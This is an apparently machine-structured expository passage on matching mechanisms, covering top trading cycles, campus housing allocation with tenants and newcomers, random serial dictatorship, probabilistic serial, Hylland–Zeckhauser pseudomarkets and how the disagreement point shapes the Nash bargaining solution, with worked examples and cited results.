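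The theorem also holds under a much weaker condition than the Pareto efficiency Ma assumed. Ekici (2024), in *Pair-efficient reallocation of indivisible objects*, requires only that no two people would both gain by swapping their assignments, and shows that TTC is still the only strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism that meets this condition. For any n ≥ 7 owners, Ekici describes rankings with only one Pareto efficient assignment but more than 2ⁿ that meet the weaker condition.

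The guarantee to owners can also be weaker. *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (Ekici and Yenmez, 2026) considers the requirement that owners keep their house if it is their favourite. With five owners, there are preference rankings for which all 120 assignments meet this requirement but only two are individually rational. Yet a strategy-proof mechanism that meets it is always individually rational. If the mechanism gave Eve a house worse than her own, she could claim that her own was her favourite and keep it.

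TTC also remains the only solution when the mechanism can use lotteries over houses, as long as each person starts with one house of their own. Donthu and colleagues show this with the stochastic-dominance versions of efficiency and IR and a weaker form of strategy-proofness, which excludes only lies that raise a person's chance of getting their favourite house.

A designer who dislikes the TTC assignment therefore has to give up one of the three properties. One possible objection is that TTC favours people whose houses are in demand. Finn and Gita both wanted Dan's house, and Finn got it only because Eve wanted Finn's house. This advantage is easier to defend if people paid for their houses than if they got them by luck.

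### Tenants and newcomers

University housing offices also have to place newcomers, who own nothing, and to fill vacant rooms. Duke and Michigan let tenants either keep their rooms or enter the lottery, a rule known as random serial dictatorship (RSD) with squatting rights. Chen and Sönmez (2002), in *Improving Efficiency of On-Campus Housing*, also list Carnegie Mellon, Northwestern and Pennsylvania among its users.

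Sönmez's lecture has a small example of what can go wrong. Tenant 1 lives in house h1, while h2 and h3 are vacant.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Newcomer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomer 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

If the tenant enters the lottery, he gets h2 in three of the six possible orders, h1 in one and h3 in two. His expected utility is

(3 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1)/6 = 17/6,

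or about 2.83. Staying gives him 3, so he stays. The newcomers both prefer h2 to h3, and whoever draws the first turn takes it. Half the time this is newcomer 2, who would rather have h1, while the tenant would rather have h2. Both would gain by swapping, but the procedure doesn't let them.

The tenant's decision is close, since he would enter if he valued h3 at more than 1.5 instead of 1. A university could therefore persuade some tenants to enter by improving its worst rooms, but others would still stay out, and some who entered would end up worse off than before.

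Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's remedy of 1999 leaves the lottery in place and changes what happens when somebody asks for an occupied house. It goes by the name "you request my house, I get your turn":

1. Everyone ranks all the houses, and a lottery puts the tenants and newcomers in a single order.
2. The first person in line takes their favourite house, the next takes their favourite of the rest, and so on, until someone requests the house of a tenant who has not yet been served.
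3. That tenant moves to the front of the line, ahead of the person who made the request, and chooses first.
4. If the requests form a loop, in which each tenant wants the next one's house and the last wants the first one's, they all get what they asked for and leave. A tenant who requests their own house is a loop of one.

Suppose the lottery order is 2, 3, 1. Newcomer 2 requests h1, so the tenant moves to the front. The tenant takes h2 and newcomer 2 gets h1, which is the swap that squatting rights can miss. Newcomer 3 gets h3. If the order is instead 3, 2, 1, newcomer 3 takes h2. Newcomer 2 then requests h1, and the tenant again moves to the front. He prefers h1 to h3, the only other house left, so he keeps h1 and newcomer 2 gets h3.

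The table below compares the results with those of an ordinary lottery that the tenant must enter. Each cell lists the houses that tenant 1, newcomer 2 and newcomer 3 receive, in that order.

| Lottery order | Compulsory RSD | You request my house |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | h2, h1, h3 | h2, h1, h3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | h2, h3, h1 | h2, h3, h1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | h2, h1, h3 | h2, h1, h3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | h3, h1, h2 | h2, h1, h3 |
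| 3, 1, 2 | h1, h3, h2 | h1, h3, h2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | h3, h1, h2 | h1, h3, h2 |

The two procedures differ only in the orders that put the tenant last, where RSD would leave him with h3. In general, nobody can take a tenant's house before the tenant has had a turn, and the tenant can always keep it at that turn. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proved that the procedure is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof for every order.

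They also proved that it is a form of TTC in which an occupied house points to its tenant and a vacant one points to whoever is highest in the order. It is the same as Gale's original procedure if everyone is a tenant, and the same as RSD if everyone is a newcomer.

In this example, then, the guarantee costs nothing in Pareto efficiency, but it does affect who gets what. The expected utilities are:

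| | Tenant 1 | Newcomer 2 | Newcomer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting rights (tenant stays out) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Compulsory RSD | 2.83 | 3 | 2.83 | 8.67 |
| You request my house, random order | 3.67 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 8.5 |
| You request my house, newcomers first | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Both newcomers would do better if the university forced the tenant into the lottery, because they could then sometimes push him into h3. Newcomer 3 does slightly worse under the random-order remedy than under squatting rights, because the tenant competes for h2. In this example, the university can avoid that loss by putting newcomers ahead of tenants in the lottery order. The tenant and newcomer 2 then each gain half a point compared with squatting rights, and newcomer 3 does no worse. Sönmez and Ünver proved that, when there are as many vacant houses as newcomers, putting newcomers first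 is equivalent to giving each newcomer a vacant house at random and then running ordinary TTC.

### A laboratory comparison

These proofs assume that people understand the rules. Chen and Sönmez tested this with 480 undergraduates at the University of Michigan, in 24 sessions held in September 1999 and September 2000. Half the sessions used RSD with squatting rights and half used TTC. In the basic design, a session had eight tenants, four newcomers and twelve houses of eight types. Each type was worth between $1 and $15 to a participant, and participants knew only their own values. Each tenant's current house was between their second and seventh choice. Participants played once, without practice, and had ten minutes to decide.

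Tenants could opt out under both mechanisms. Opting out can never help them under TTC, so in theory all of them should have taken part. Efficiency in the table below is the group's total earnings as a share of what an efficient assignment would have paid. In the sessions with randomly drawn values, efficient assignments paid different totals, so the researchers used an average.

| | Squatting rights | TTC |
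|---|---|---|
| Tenants who took part | 46.9% | 78.8% |
| Efficiency, basic design | 75.4% | 88.9% |
| Efficiency, groups of 60 | 74.2% | 87.5% |
| Efficiency, randomly drawn values | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Participants who ranked honestly | 73.5% | 70.9% |

Top trading cycles (TTC) was significantly more efficient in all three designs. Differences in participation explain the gap, since honesty barely differed between the mechanisms. The size of the gain is less certain, because it fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5 when the researchers drew the values at random instead of choosing them. *An experimental study of house allocation mechanisms* (Chen and Sönmez, 2004) found two versions of TTC significantly more efficient than squatting rights when participants also knew one another's values.

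About a fifth of the tenants still opted out of TTC, even though taking part could not leave them with a worse house. Almost half of those whose house was worth $12 or more opted out, while nobody with a house worth $5 or less did. Chen and Sönmez suggest that people who were content with their house didn't bother to work through the instructions, though some may have tried and not understood them. Under both mechanisms, most of the dishonest rankings moved a type of house with a vacancy above one without, as if participants thought asking for an occupied house was risky.

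The researchers then simulated larger markets and other kinds of behaviour. With 1,500 people who behaved like the participants, efficiency was 91.1% under TTC and 80.7% under squatting rights. If everyone ranked honestly, efficiency under squatting rights would rise by at most 3.6%, because cautious tenants would still stay out. TTC could reach 100% if everyone understood it and took part. But TTC's advantage shrank as more simulated people submitted random rankings, and it disappeared when all decisions were random. A housing office that adopts TTC without explaining it well may therefore see little of the benefit.

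Laboratory experiments can't show how tenants behave when the house is a real home. When they published, Chen and Sönmez knew of no systematic field study of squatting rights. Their evidence from outside the laboratory was Michigan's after-market for leases, which suggests that the lottery left some students wanting to trade. The rules allowed returning students to pass a lease only to new students.

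### What the result depends on

Ma's theorem assumes strict preferences. With ties, an organiser can still run TTC by fixing in advance how to break them, and owners remain protected, but the outcome can be inefficient. Suppose Dan likes Eve's and Finn's houses equally, and better than his own. Eve wants Dan's house most, and Finn wants Eve's. If the organiser breaks Dan's tie in favour of Eve's house, Dan and Eve swap and Finn keeps his own. If Dan had taken Finn's house instead, Eve could still have had Dan's and Finn could have had Eve's, leaving Finn better off and nobody worse off. Breaking the tie in favour of Finn's house causes the same problem when Finn wants Dan's house most and Eve wants Finn's.

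More elaborate trading procedures avoid this problem and remain strategy-proof. However, according to Sandholtz, Ehlers proved in 2002 that when ties are unrestricted, no efficient mechanism can stop groups from gaining by lying. Ties do less harm when everyone agrees on which options are tied. Berkeley, for example, asks students to rank combinations of building and floor plan, and treats rooms with the same combination as equivalent. Sandholtz and Tai found that in such cases TTC with fixed tie-breaking is again efficient, and groups can't gain by lying.

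Even then, it isn't the only such mechanism. Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, constructs another for five owners, three with houses of one type and two with houses of another. It is individually rational, efficient and immune to group lying, but no version of TTC with fixed tie-breaking always gives every owner a house they like exactly as much as the one this mechanism gives them. The proof of Ma's theorem fails here because it requires that owners can rank the house they receive first and their own second, with no other house tied with either. They can't do this when one of those houses has an identical copy.

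The theorem also assumes that a trade can involve any number of people. Suppose only two-way swaps are practical, and three owners are arranged in a circle. Each likes the next person's house best, the previous person's second and their own least. Whichever two swap, one of them gets only their second choice and would rather trade with the owner left out, who would agree. Ekici and Yenmez prove that whenever the organiser caps the size of trades below the size of the market, no strategy-proof mechanism can satisfy even three weak requirements together: people whose favourite house is their own keep it, two people who most want each other's houses swap, and someone who misses their first choice gets their second if its owner most wants to trade with them.

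Finally, each person must own exactly one house outright. Ekici cites a 1999 result by Sönmez that, in a broad class of allocation problems, a mechanism can be efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof only if everyone is indifferent among all the assignments in the core. That condition holds in Shapley and Scarf's market because the core contains a single assignment, but it can fail when people own several objects. If people instead own chances of getting houses, the stochastic-dominance versions of the three properties are incompatible when there are four or more people.

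## Which lotteries leave no one below a uniform random draw?

When three new housemates move in, nobody owns a room yet, so a mechanism can't protect them by giving back what they already had. Each person's outside option is instead a uniform random draw, which is worth the average of their values for the rooms. In the related problem of dividing a quantity of one good, the corresponding requirement is the equal division lower bound, which *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) defines as giving each agent an allotment at least as good as equal division. *Egalitarianism of Random Assignment Mechanisms* (Aziz, Chen and colleagues, 2015) calls a lottery proportional if it gives every agent at least 1/n of their total value for all the objects, which is the same as leaving no one below a uniform random draw.

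A uniform random draw meets this condition but ignores people's preferences. Random serial dictatorship (RSD), probabilistic serial (PS) and Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket use those preferences and still leave no one worse off than under the draw.

### Taking turns in a random order

Suppose an agent has the k-th turn under RSD. The agents ahead of her have taken only k − 1 objects, so at least one of her k best is still free. She therefore gets an object worth at least vₖ, her value for her k-th best. Each turn is equally likely, so her expected utility is at least

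(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n,

which is the value of the uniform draw.

Under random serial dictatorship (RSD), an agent has a k/n chance of getting one of the first k turns, and any of those turns gives her one of her k best objects. Her chance of a top-k object is therefore at least k/n, while a uniform draw gives her exactly k/n. This holds for every k, so her RSD lottery stochastically dominates the draw, and her expected value is at least as high under RSD for any values consistent with her ranking.

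This proof holds however the other agents behave. Even if they lie about their rankings or conspire against her, an agent who reports honestly does at least as well as in the draw. The orders also don't have to be equally likely, as long as each agent is equally likely to get each turn. For example, an organiser could write down one list and start at a random point in it, going back to the top after the last name.

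An agent's chance can equal the bound, as Ben's 2/3 chance of getting one of his top two rooms does. If all the agents have the same ranking, the k-th agent in line always gets the k-th best object, and RSD gives everyone the same lottery as a uniform draw.

### Envy-free lotteries

PS also satisfies the condition, because it is envy-free. If the mechanism hands out every object, the values one agent places on everyone's lotteries, including her own, add up to her total value for all the objects. Their average is therefore her value for the uniform draw. An agent without envy values her own lottery at least as highly as any other, so it is worth at least the average to her.

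Under PS, for example, Ada's lottery would be worth 5 to Ben, his own is worth 7.25 and Cleo's would be worth 6.75. These add up to 19, the sum of his values for the three rooms, and a third of that, 6.33, is what the uniform draw is worth to him. The mechanism has to hand out every object, though. If an organiser left all three rooms empty, nobody would be envious, but everyone would do worse than in the draw.

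Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that PS is envy-free. Let T be the time at which the last of an agent's k best objects runs out. Until then she eats only from those k objects, so she gets T units of probability from them. All agents eat at the same speed, so no one else can get more than T units from the same objects. Her chance of a top-k object, by her own ranking, is therefore at least as high as anyone else's, for every k. It is also at least k/n, because n agents need at least k/n units of time to eat k objects.

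A lottery can meet the guarantee without being envy-free. Ben envies Cleo under RSD, but he does better than the uniform draw because Ada's lottery is worth only 5 to him. With two agents, the two conditions are equivalent.

### Buying chances with artificial money

Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket, which they published in 1979, uses people's values as well as their rankings. It works as follows:

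1. Each agent gets a budget of 1 in artificial money, which is worthless outside the market.
2. Each object has a price for a whole unit of probability. If the loft costs 1.6, half a chance of it costs 0.8.
3. Each agent buys the lottery they like best among those that cost at most 1 and whose probabilities add up to one.
4. The organiser looks for equilibrium prices, at which the agents together buy exactly one unit of each object.

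Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that such prices always exist. *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (Tröbst and Vazirani, 2025) restates their result that the outcome is envy-free and ex ante efficient. For efficiency, an agent who likes several affordable lotteries equally must buy the cheapest.

Together, the agents buy exactly one unit of each object, so the prices add up to their total spending, which is at most n. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) use the same sum to bound prices in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*. A uniform draw contains 1/n of each object, so it costs at most n/n = 1. Every agent can afford it, so whatever they buy instead must be at least as good.

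When budgets are equal, the guarantee also follows from envy-freeness, since people can afford each other's lotteries. But the argument from prices also covers unequal budgets. The uniform draw never costs more than the average budget, so anyone with at least that much can afford it, even if they envy someone richer.

In one equilibrium for the three housemates, the price is 30/19 (about 1.58) for the loft, 27/19 (about 1.42) for the garden room and zero for the street room. Ada buys a 63% chance of the loft, Cleo buys a 70% chance of the garden room, and Ben buys the remaining chances of both. Each housemate's remaining probability goes to the street room.

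| Expected utility | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| RSD | 7 | 6.5 | 8.33 |
| PS | 7 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| Pseudomarket | 7.8 | 6.33 | 7.04 |

Ben gets no more than the value of the uniform draw. At these prices, the loft and the garden room are equally good value for money to him, and the street room is worthless to him. Every lottery that uses up his budget, including the uniform draw, is therefore worth the same to him.

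Ben's guarantee here also depends on his exact values. His chance of getting one of his top two rooms is 66.3%, below the 66.7% he would have in the draw, so his lottery does not dominate the draw. If he valued the garden room at 9.9 but had reported 9, the draw would be worth 6.63 to him and the lottery only 6.6. Under RSD and PS, the guarantee holds as long as he ranks the rooms correctly.

### Before the draw, not after it

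All three guarantees concern expected utility before the draw. After the draw, someone gets the street room, which is worth 4 to Ada, less than her average of 4.67, and nothing to the other two. So every matching leaves someone with a room worth less to them than a new draw would be. Aziz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the agents value only one object, so everyone but its recipient gets nothing they value.

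Once the assignment is known, a tenant who had the right to keep her house can check that she got one at least as good, but a housemate whose outside option is a random draw can't make a similar check. The guarantee can persuade Ben to sign up, but it can't make him content with the street room. If anyone could demand a new draw, no assignment would ever be final.

### What rankings leave out

An agent can do no worse than the uniform draw and still get much less than a better mechanism could have given her. In the earlier variant of the example, where all three housemates ranked the rooms the same way, RSD and PS gave everyone exactly the uniform draw, although all three would have done better if Ada had taken the garden room and the others had tossed a coin for the loft. The pseudomarket produces that lottery with prices of 2 for the loft, 1 for the garden room and 0 for the street room.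 Ada spends her whole budget on the garden room, and Ben and Cleo each buy half the loft.

The gap can be larger with more agents. Tröbst and Vazirani cite examples by Immorlica and colleagues in which everyone has the same ranking, but a different envy-free lottery would multiply every agent's utility under PS by a factor that grows like log n. Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, proved that no lottery can multiply everybody's utility under PS by more than ln n + 1, which is about 5.6 for 100 agents.

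One agent can lose far more than that. In an example by Abebe and colleagues, agent 1 values item 1 at 1 and everything else at 0. Each other agent values item 1 at 1, an item of their own at 1 − ε for a tiny ε, and the rest at 0. Under RSD, whoever goes first takes item 1, so agent 1 gets it with probability 1/n and has an expected utility of 1/n, the same as in the uniform draw.

If the other agents all took their own items and left item 1 to agent 1, each would lose at most ε/n compared with RSD. With 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the other 99 would together lose less than 0.01, while agent 1 would gain 0.99. Abebe and colleagues compare mechanisms with the Nash bargaining solution, using the uniform draw as the disagreement point. As ε shrinks, the Nash solution gives agent 1 a utility close to 1, about n times what RSD gives.

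An ordinal mechanism might avoid this particular failure, because agent 1's ranking differs from the others'. The next step in the argument removes that clue:

- Agents 1 to n − 1 all rank item 1 first, and each has a different second choice.
- The last agent values item 1 at 0 and all the other items at 1.
- Agent 1 values their second choice at only ε. Agents 2 to n − 1 value theirs at 1 − ε.

The rankings of the first n − 1 agents have the same form, so they don't show who needs item 1 most. Under any ordinal mechanism, at least one of these agents gets item 1 with probability at most 1/(n − 1). The rankings are consistent with this being the agent with no good second choice, so suppose it is. As ε approaches 0, their utility is at most 1/(n − 1), while the Nash benchmark gives them 1. Every ordinal mechanism, truthful or not, can therefore fall short of the benchmark by a factor of at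 least n − 1.

The uniform draw never falls short by more than a factor of n, because it gives everyone at least 1/n of the value of their favourite object. So in the worst case, an organiser who collects rankings can do hardly any better than one who ignores them. Aziz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the smallest share of their own total value that any agent gets. By this measure, the worst-case performance of every ordinal mechanism falls in proportion to 1/n or faster, and RSD and PS match that rate. They also note that these worst cases are extreme and may be uncommon in practice.

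The factor depends on where the value scale starts. If every item were worth one unit more to everyone, agent 1 would get 1 + 1/n under RSD in the first example and about 2 in the benchmark, so the factor would be below two. The extra unit doesn't change the Nash solution, which depends only on gains over the draw. RSD looks even worse when measured by those gains, because it gives agent 1 no gain over the draw.

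Asking agents for their values may not help agent 1 either. In the first example, the pseudomarket has an equilibrium in which item 1 costs n and everything else is free. The other agents have nothing else to spend their money on, so each buys 1/n of item 1 even though they hardly prefer it to their own item. Agent 1 again gets 1/n. The outcome is ex ante efficient because the others would lose a little by giving up their shares, and agent 1 has nothing to compensate them with. Agent 1 does better under the Nash benchmark, where a large gain for one agent can outweigh tiny losses for the others.

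### Truthfulness

An organiser who asks agents for their values also has to allow for false reports. Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more agents, no mechanism is at once truthful, ex ante efficient and symmetric, meaning that it treats agents with identical reports alike.

Any two of these properties are compatible. RSD is truthful and symmetric, but it isn't ex ante efficient, as the example of the housemates with identical rankings showed. The pseudomarket is symmetric and ex ante efficient if the organiser chooses an equilibrium that treats identical agents alike, but it isn't truthful. Letting agents choose in a fixed order is truthful and ex ante efficient if their rankings have no ties, but whoever chooses last may do worse than in the random draw.

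In the original example, Ben can gain by claiming that the garden room is worth 9.5 to him instead of 9. In the resulting equilibrium, the loft is slightly cheaper and the garden room slightly more expensive, and his true expected utility rises from 6.333 to 6.342. This gain is tiny, but Abebe and colleagues warn that the incentives to lie in a pseudomarket can be strong, especially when there are few agents. They weaken in large markets. Tröbst and Vazirani cite a 2018 result by He and colleagues that agents stop gaining from lying in the limit, when every agent has many copies.

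The conflict remains under a weaker kind of efficiency. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that, with four or more agents, no mechanism is strategy-proof, symmetric and ordinally efficient, as Mennle and Seuken (2020) recount in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*.

### Finding the prices

Even if everyone reports honestly, the organiser has to find the equilibrium prices. In *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the difficulty of doing this may be the main reason pseudomarkets aren't more common. Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof shows that prices exist but doesn't give a fast way to find them. Vazirani and Yannakakis found markets in which every equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so fractions can't describe the answer exactly. According to Tröbst and Vazirani, a general algorithm from 2017 has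 to go through at least n to the power 5n² cases for n people, which is about 3 × 10²¹ for three housemates.

Approximate prices are also hard to find. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (2021) proves that finding them to high precision is PPAD-complete, even if each agent uses only four different values. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

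That result left open whether a fixed margin of error would make the problem easy. Braverman and colleagues showed that it remains PPAD-hard for some fixed margin if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, and OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026. Liu and colleagues then showed that the exact problem is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game.

They also found an efficient algorithm with a larger margin of error. If each agent's values run from 0 to 1, it lets agents overspend by at most about 0.076 and leaves each within about 0.076 of the best lottery they could afford. Overspending can push the sum of the prices above n, so a uniform draw may cost more than 1 and the guarantee becomes approximate.

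Tröbst and Vazirani proved that finding a lottery that is both envy-free and ex ante efficient is PPAD-complete, even if prices don't have to support it. An organiser who needs a fast algorithm therefore has to relax one of the two properties, and the choice affects the guarantee that no one does worse than under a uniform random draw.

Tröbst and Vazirani keep efficiency and relax envy-freeness. They use a version of Nash bargaining to quickly compute a lottery in which each agent values their own allocation at least about half as much as anyone else's. The averaging argument then shows only that each agent gets at least a little over half the value of the uniform draw. Garg and colleagues instead keep envy-freeness and relax efficiency. Their algorithm finds an envy-free lottery that no other lottery can improve on for everyone by a factor of more than about 1.44. If that lottery assigns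 every object, no agent does worse than in the uniform draw.

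## How does the disagreement point change the Nash bargaining solution?

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the agents' gains over a disagreement point, so changing that point can change how much each agent is guaranteed. Tröbst and Vazirani compute a Nash bargaining lottery that can leave an agent with little more than half the value of a uniform draw. Abebe and colleagues judge other mechanisms against a Nash bargaining solution with a different disagreement point, and theirs never gives an agent less than the value of a uniform draw.

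### Nash's formula

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who can cooperate in more than one way. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of utilities. Because they can also agree on a lottery, the pairs form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points. Without an agreement they get the disagreement point d, and Nash considered only cases in which both could do better than that. He looked for a rule that selects one pair. Hosseini and Vazirani (2021), in *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets*, give his conditions for any number of agents:

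- **Pareto efficiency:** no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- **Symmetry:** renumbering the agents only renumbers their payoffs.
- **Invariance:** if an agent's utilities, including dᵢ, are all multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant, the agent's payoff changes in the same way and nobody else's changes.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing outcomes that the rule did not select leaves its choice unchanged.

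Only one rule meets all four. Among the outcomes that give every agent at least dᵢ, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

The restriction to outcomes with uᵢ ≥ dᵢ is necessary because the product of two losses is also positive. It makes the solution individually rational, but only relative to the d in the formula. An agent whose real outside option is better than dᵢ may receive less than that option.

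Nash's proof for two people starts by setting d at zero and rescaling the utilities so that the feasible pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a pair and (1, 1), with a small enough weight on that pair, would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require the rule to select (1, 1). Reducing the square to the actual feasible set removes only outcomes that the rule did not select, so the rule still selects (1, 1).

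We can test whether an outcome is the solution by adding up the percentage changes in the agents' gains from a small move towards any other outcome. At the solution this sum is never positive, because otherwise the move would increase the product of the gains.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill values his goods at 12 and Jack values his at 6, so the disagreement point d is (12, 6). In the solution, Bill keeps his box and gives Jack a book, whip, ball and bat in return for a pen, toy and knife. Bill then has 24 and Jack has 11, gains of 12 and 5. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so returning it would cut Bill's gain by 50% and raise Jack's by only 40%.

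### What a better fallback is worth

If Jack's payoff from failed talks were 8 instead of 6, the same trade would give him a gain of only 3. Keeping the knife would increase that gain by two thirds and reduce Bill's by half, so the solution would let Jack keep it with probability 1/4. This would raise Jack's payoff to 11.5 and lower Bill's to 22.5.

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that under all the best-known bargaining solutions, an agent's payoff rises or stays the same when their disagreement payoff rises and the feasible set and everyone else's disagreement payoffs stay fixed. Jack, for example, gets nothing extra until his disagreement payoff passes 7, because up to that point the knife is still worth proportionally more to Bill.

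With three or more agents, raising one agent's disagreement payoff can also benefit another agent. Suppose three friends use a lottery to choose between a cottage by the sea and one in the mountains. Two of them value the sea at 1 and the mountains at 0, and the third has the opposite values. If all of them get 0 without an agreement, the Nash solution maximises x²(1 − x), where x is the chance of the sea, so x = 2/3. If the disagreement payoff of one friend who prefers the sea rose to 1/3, x would rise to about 0.74. The other friend who prefers the sea would gain just as much, even though their own disagreement payoff would still be 0.

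*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) considers the stricter requirement that an agent's payoff must fall whenever anyone else's disagreement payoff rises. Together with other axioms, this leads to weighted egalitarian solutions, which divide the gains in fixed proportions. Those solutions depend on comparing units of utility between agents, which Nash's invariance condition is meant to avoid.

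### Zero or the uniform draw

Nash's theory takes the disagreement point as given, so a designer has to supply it. Esteban and Sákovics instead derive it from the feasible outcomes, using a rule for how the conflict would end if the parties failed to agree. In matching, the two usual choices are zero and the uniform draw.

Nash also set the disagreement point to zero, but only after choosing utility scales on which zero meant no cooperation. On such a scale, Bill's utility of 12 without cooperation becomes 0. Hosseini and Vazirani's basic model keeps the agents' reported values unchanged and sets d to zero, so the result depends on where each agent's scale starts. Abebe and colleagues set dᵢ to the average of agent i's values.

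The two choices give the housemates different lotteries, though neither leaves anyone below the draw:

| Expected utility | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Nash solution, d = 0 | 5.13 | 8.56 | 9.51 |
| Nash solution, d = uniform draw | 5.84 | 8.29 | 8.50 |

Both lotteries mix the same three matchings. Random serial dictatorship also uses these matchings when Ada or Ben takes the loft, but the two lotteries give them different chances and never give Cleo the garden room when Ben has the loft. In all three matchings, Ada's utility plus 0.6 times Ben's plus 0.54 times Cleo's equals 15.4. It is as if the housemates were dividing a cake of 15.4 units, where each unit gives Ada a utility of 1, Ben 1/0.6 or Cleo 1/0.54. The Nash solution gives each housemate enough cake to reach their disagreement payoff and divides the rest equally.

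With d = 0, each housemate gets 5.13 units. With the uniform draw as d, the disagreement payoffs use up 11.89 units, and each housemate gets their own disagreement payoff plus a third of the remaining 3.51. Ada does better than with d = 0 because her disagreement payoff is large compared with what she could get by agreement. As long as the same three matchings are in use, each extra point of disagreement payoff raises her utility by 2/3 of a point. She gains the extra point, but the amount that all three divide shrinks by a point, which reduces her share by a third of a point.

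### An agent below the draw

Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, give a two-agent example in which the choice of disagreement point matters more. In Tröbst and Vazirani's version, agent A values object 1 at 1 and object 2 at 0, while agent B values object 1 at 2 and object 2 at 1. Let p be A's chance of getting object 1. A's expected utility is p, and B's is 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p.

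With d = 0, the Nash solution maximises p(2 − p), which rises until p = 1, so A gets object 1 for certain. B gets object 2, which is worth 1 to her, although a coin toss would have given her 1.5 on average. The product is higher than under the coin toss because A's utility doubles while B's falls by only a third.

With the coin toss as the disagreement point, A accepts only p ≥ 1/2 and B accepts only p ≤ 1/2, so the coin toss is the only outcome both accept. Strictly speaking, the example then falls outside Nash's theory, because they cannot both gain. Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudomarket also gives the coin toss.

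B does badly with d = 0 because object 2 gives her a secure minimum that A lacks. The size of that minimum matters:

| B's values | A's chance of object 1 | B's utility, d = 0 | Coin toss for B | Share of coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 11 and 10 | 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 95% |

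Aziz and Brown's example uses the values 3 and 2. In every row, B prefers object 1 by one point, and she would get the coin toss if d were the coin toss.

The shortfall also depends on the rule that everyone gets exactly one object. If the objects were divisible and B could take more than one unit in total, the Nash solution with d = 0 would give her all of object 2 and a quarter of object 1. She would value that at 1.5, the same as half of each. Hosseini and Vazirani recount a general result from *Time-Efficient Algorithms for Nash-Bargaining-Based Matching Market Models* (2021) that, without the one-object rule, the Nash solution with d = 0 is the same as the outcome of a market in which everyone has an equal budget and so can afford an equal share of everything. Zero is also a natural disagreement point in that market because an agent can end up with nothing, whereas B always gets at least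 1 in the matching problem.

### How large the shortfall can be

Tröbst and Vazirani proved that the solution with d = 0 is 2-envy-free, meaning no agent values another's lottery at more than twice their own. To see why, suppose an agent values someone else's lottery at α times their own, and the two exchange 1% of their lotteries. The first agent's utility rises by (α − 1)%. The other agent's utility falls by at most 1%, even if the share they receive is worthless to them. The percentage changes therefore add up to at least (α − 2)%. At the solution this sum can't be positive, so α is at most 2.

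A bound on the loss compared with the uniform draw follows from their theorem. Let u be an agent's utility. The agent values each of the other n − 1 lotteries at no more than 2u, and all n lotteries together contain every object exactly once. The agent's total value for the objects is therefore at most u + 2(n − 1)u = (2n − 1)u. The uniform draw is worth 1/n of that total, so

u ≥ n/(2n − 1) × the value of the uniform draw.

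The bound is 2/3 for two agents, which is exactly what B gets in the example. It falls to 60% for three agents and about 53% for ten, and approaches 50% as the number of agents grows.

The bound can't be improved for any number of agents. Tröbst and Vazirani describe a market with n − 1 identical good objects and one bad one. One agent values a good object at 2 and the bad one at 1, while everyone else values them at 1 and 0. With d = 0, the first agent always gets the bad object, which is worth 1 to that agent, while the uniform draw would have been worth (2n − 1)/n.

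Many agents have a better guarantee than this. Hosseini and Vazirani show that, for every m, an agent gets at least the total value of their m best objects divided by n + m. With ten agents and m = 5, an agent who values five objects at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 and the rest at 0 is guaranteed at least 30/15 = 2, compared with 3 in the uniform draw. An agent who wants only one object gets at least n/(n + 1) of the uniform draw's value. The loss can approach half only for agents who, like B, value almost every object.

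If every value is either 0 or 1, the Nash solution with d = 0 gives no agent less utility than the draw. Aziz and Brown proved that it then gives each agent the same utility as does the pseudomarket, which is envy-free.

### Incentives to lie

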